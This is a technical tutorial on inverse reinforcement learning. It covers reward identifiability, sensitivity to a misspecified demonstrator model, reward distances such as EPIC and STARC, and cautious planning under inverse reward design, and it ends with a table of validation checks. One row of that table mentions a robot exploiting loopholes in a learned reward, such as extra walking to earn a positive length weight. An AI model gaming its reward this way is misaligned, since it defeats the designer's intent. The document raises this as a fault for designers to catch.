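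These theorems assume that the policy is known exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use an example to show how much can go wrong with a finite number of demonstrations. An agent earns 1 for each step in a good state and nothing in a bad one. In the first environment, its actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the two environments together are enough to identify the reward in theory.

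In practice, a reversed reward fits almost as well. If β is 0.01, the agent in the bad state avoids the worse action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed one. An observer would need about 50,000 choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. If the robot then used the reversed reward where its actions control the next state, it would tend to leave the good state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are, using angles between their sets of possible shapings. A reward learned from two sufficiently different environments is guaranteed to transfer to any other. If it is learned from only one, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

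### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far, the owner has behaved exactly as the causal entropy model assumes. Real people may discount the future differently, misjudge risks or make systematic mistakes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which of these departures from the model would change the inferred preferences. They treated two rewards as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order, and identified the three changes that preserve this ranking: potential shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

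Their follow-up, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the size of the error. Let f be the assumed model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the way the person really behaves. The main condition for f to be ε-robust to g is

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.

Here R₂ is the true reward, R₁ is one that the learner might infer from the behaviour, and d is a distance between rewards. It is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The full definition also requires that f give an error of at most ε when f is correct, that f be able to produce any policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

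Skalse and Abate prove that with any continuous model of behaviour, including the causal entropy model, a tiny error in the model can make someone's preferences look like the opposite preferences. For example, suppose one owner has a weight of −0.001 on length and another has +0.001. With dry routes of length 1 and 3, the first owner takes the short route 50.05% of the time and the second 49.95%, so a tiny error could make one look like the other. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward large while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

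Two more theorems cover wrong parameters. They show that no error in the discount factor or the dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. (For the discount factor, this requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.)

A wrong discount can cause trouble. Suppose the owner can walk straight to her desk or go via the printer, and we add 950 to the reward for walking to the printer and subtract 1,000 from the reward for going on to the desk. With γ at 0.95, the changes cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. With γ at 0.94, the printer route gains 10 in discounted reward.

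The dynamics can cause the same problem in the wet-floor room. If the floor is wet 20% of the time, adding 50 to the length weight and 500 to the wet-floor weight raises the value of each route by 150. If it is wet 21% of the time, the same change raises the short route's value by 155 and the long one's by 150. Someone who assumed 20% could not use trips in that room to detect the extra 5 points.

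The causal entropy model does tolerate a wrong estimate of how noisy the person is, since this only rescales the reward.

### How worrying the worst case is

These theorems are about guarantees, which a single bad pair of rewards can break. The wet-floor counterexample needed a weight in the hundreds, which an algorithm that starts at zero or penalises large weights would be unlikely to return. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case. They suggest considering only plausible rewards, or asking how probable a large error is. The first approach fails if the true reward is judged implausible.

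In the wet-floor example, an ordinary error in the probability that the floor is wet does moderate harm. Suppose the designer knows that the length weight is −0.5. The owner's 70% then implies a wet-floor weight of −0.76 if the floor is wet 20% of the time, −0.73 if 21%, and −1.53, about twice the first weight, if 10%.

Some broader evidence supports this more hopeful view. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Villin and colleagues also prove that their transfer guarantees still hold when the expert is misspecified, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorems, because Villin and colleagues limit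 the size of the weights and measure the loss from using the learned reward, while Skalse and Abate consider how far apart two rewards could be. The added error may still be large for a person with strong biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both the reward and a model of the demonstrator from the demonstrator's behaviour alone. Learning both therefore requires further data or assumptions. The paper itself learns the behaviour model from training data.

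Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace a detailed model of behaviour with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward consistent with all of these limits, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. They also construct cases where a MaxEnt estimator keeps a constant error while the error bound for their method becomes arbitrarily small. However, if a stated limit is too strict, the method may exclude the true reward. A constant reward always remains in the set, so the practitioner still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards.

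### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing weights directly can be misleading, since shaping and scaling change the numbers without changing the best behaviour. EPIC, a distance that *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced, removes these differences first. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes out its two steps:

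C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

S, A and S′ are random states and actions from distributions that the user chooses. The first step cancels any potential shaping. The second step calculates ρ, the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, which does not depend on their scale or on added constants. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −1.

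EPIC is fast to compute because it doesn't require training a policy. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unfamiliar environments. But the true reward is unknown when the demonstrator is human, so the designer can only compare learned rewards with each other, for example to check whether two halves of the data produce similar rewards.

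The choice of random states and actions also matters. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. Skalse and Abate also object that moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action can push the EPIC distance close to 1, even though it leaves the action's average reward unchanged and so can't affect behaviour.

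*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC also fails to limit the loss as a share of the total reward available. It proposes a family of distances that do limit it, which Skalse and Abate use in their theorems. These distances depend on the environment. The puddle-neutral and puddle-averse weights have a STARC distance of 0 in the original room, because they rank every policy there in the same order. Their distance is 1 in the room with a wet route of length 1 and a dry route of length 2, because they rank the two routes in opposite orders. The designer can therefore rely on a small distance only in the environment used to calculate it.

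Because the STARC distance ignores scale, it can also miss differences in predicted behaviour. In the always-wet room with a dry route of length 3, both sets of weights favour the short route, so the distance is again 0. But the predicted probability of taking the short route is 71% under one set and 56% under the other, which would matter to someone forecasting how often the owner gets her shoes wet.

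### Planning with the uncertainty that remains

When more demonstrations aren't available, the robot can keep several possible rewards and plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards that a person writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If w is a possible list of true weights, then

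P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals that the written reward produces in the training environment, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards would have done. One of the paper's approximations amounts to running MaxEnt IRL as though the designer had given β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

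Suppose the list has a feature for lava, but the training environment contains none. Every path there has a lava total of zero, so the lava weight has no effect on exp(β w·φ̃) or Z(w), and seeing the written reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, so the robot should treat the weight of any feature that never varied as unknown, even if the algorithm returned a precise number such as zero.

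The robot then samples several lists of weights and chooses the path whose lowest reward under any of them, its worst case, is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got more reliable results by taking the worst case separately at each step than by taking it over the whole path. Because rewards are relative, they also had to choose a reference point, and giving the average features from training a reward of zero worked best.

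Suppose the wet-floor robot uses this method and can't tell the puddle-neutral weights from the puddle-averse ones. It has to choose between the wet route of length 1 and the dry route of length 2. Relative to the owner's average trip, the worst-case value is −0.35 for the wet route and −0.17 for the dry one, so the robot sensibly takes the dry route.

The main experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered it in four versions of the task.

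- **Lava has its own feature.** A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through lava, while the cautious robot avoided it.
- **Two sensors disagree.** Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.
- **The robot has only raw observations.** Each terrain produced a different pattern across 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. The cautious robot still avoided lava, even though nobody had given it a lava feature.
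- **A classifier labels the terrain first.** The classifier knew only dirt, grass and targets, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target. This version was much harder for every method.

The classifier did worst because it discarded the information that lava was different. Caution can protect a robot from a missing label if the robot's measurements still register something unusual, but it can't help if the new object looks identical to a familiar one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the rewards the method considers must include a good approximation of the true one. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, so they expected asking the designer questions to be important.

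### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need no new demonstrations, and to fix each fault before moving on. If the fit hasn't converged, for example, a failed prediction in a new room is weak evidence about the owner's preferences.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a reward, simulate a demonstrator with it, and measure how closely the method recovers it | Programming errors, or too few demonstrations | Ways in which the real person differs from the simulated one |
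| 2. Compare the demonstrated and predicted feature averages | A fit that has not converged, or averages that no policy can match | A missing feature, since the averages can match without it |
| 3. Split the prediction errors by room, time and person | A missing feature that differs between these groups | A missing feature that is the same in every group |
| 4. Refit from several starting weights and look for directions with no curvature | Weights that the demonstrations do not determine | A precise but wrong weight that has absorbed the effect of a missing feature |
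| 5. Refit with other plausible discount factors, dynamics and models of the demonstrator | Conclusions that depend on one of these assumptions | A mistake common to all the models tried |
| 6. Find a new environment where the remaining rewards disagree, record predictions, then collect demonstrations there | Weights that fit the original room but do not transfer | A feature that matters only in some third environment |
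| 7. Train a robot on the reward in simulation and have the owner watch what it does | Loopholes, such as extra walking to earn a positive weight on length | Situations that the simulator leaves out, or faults the owner does not notice |
| 8. During use, compare each feature with its range in the demonstrations, and plan cautiously or ask when it falls outside | New situations that the features can register | A new object that looks familiar to every feature |
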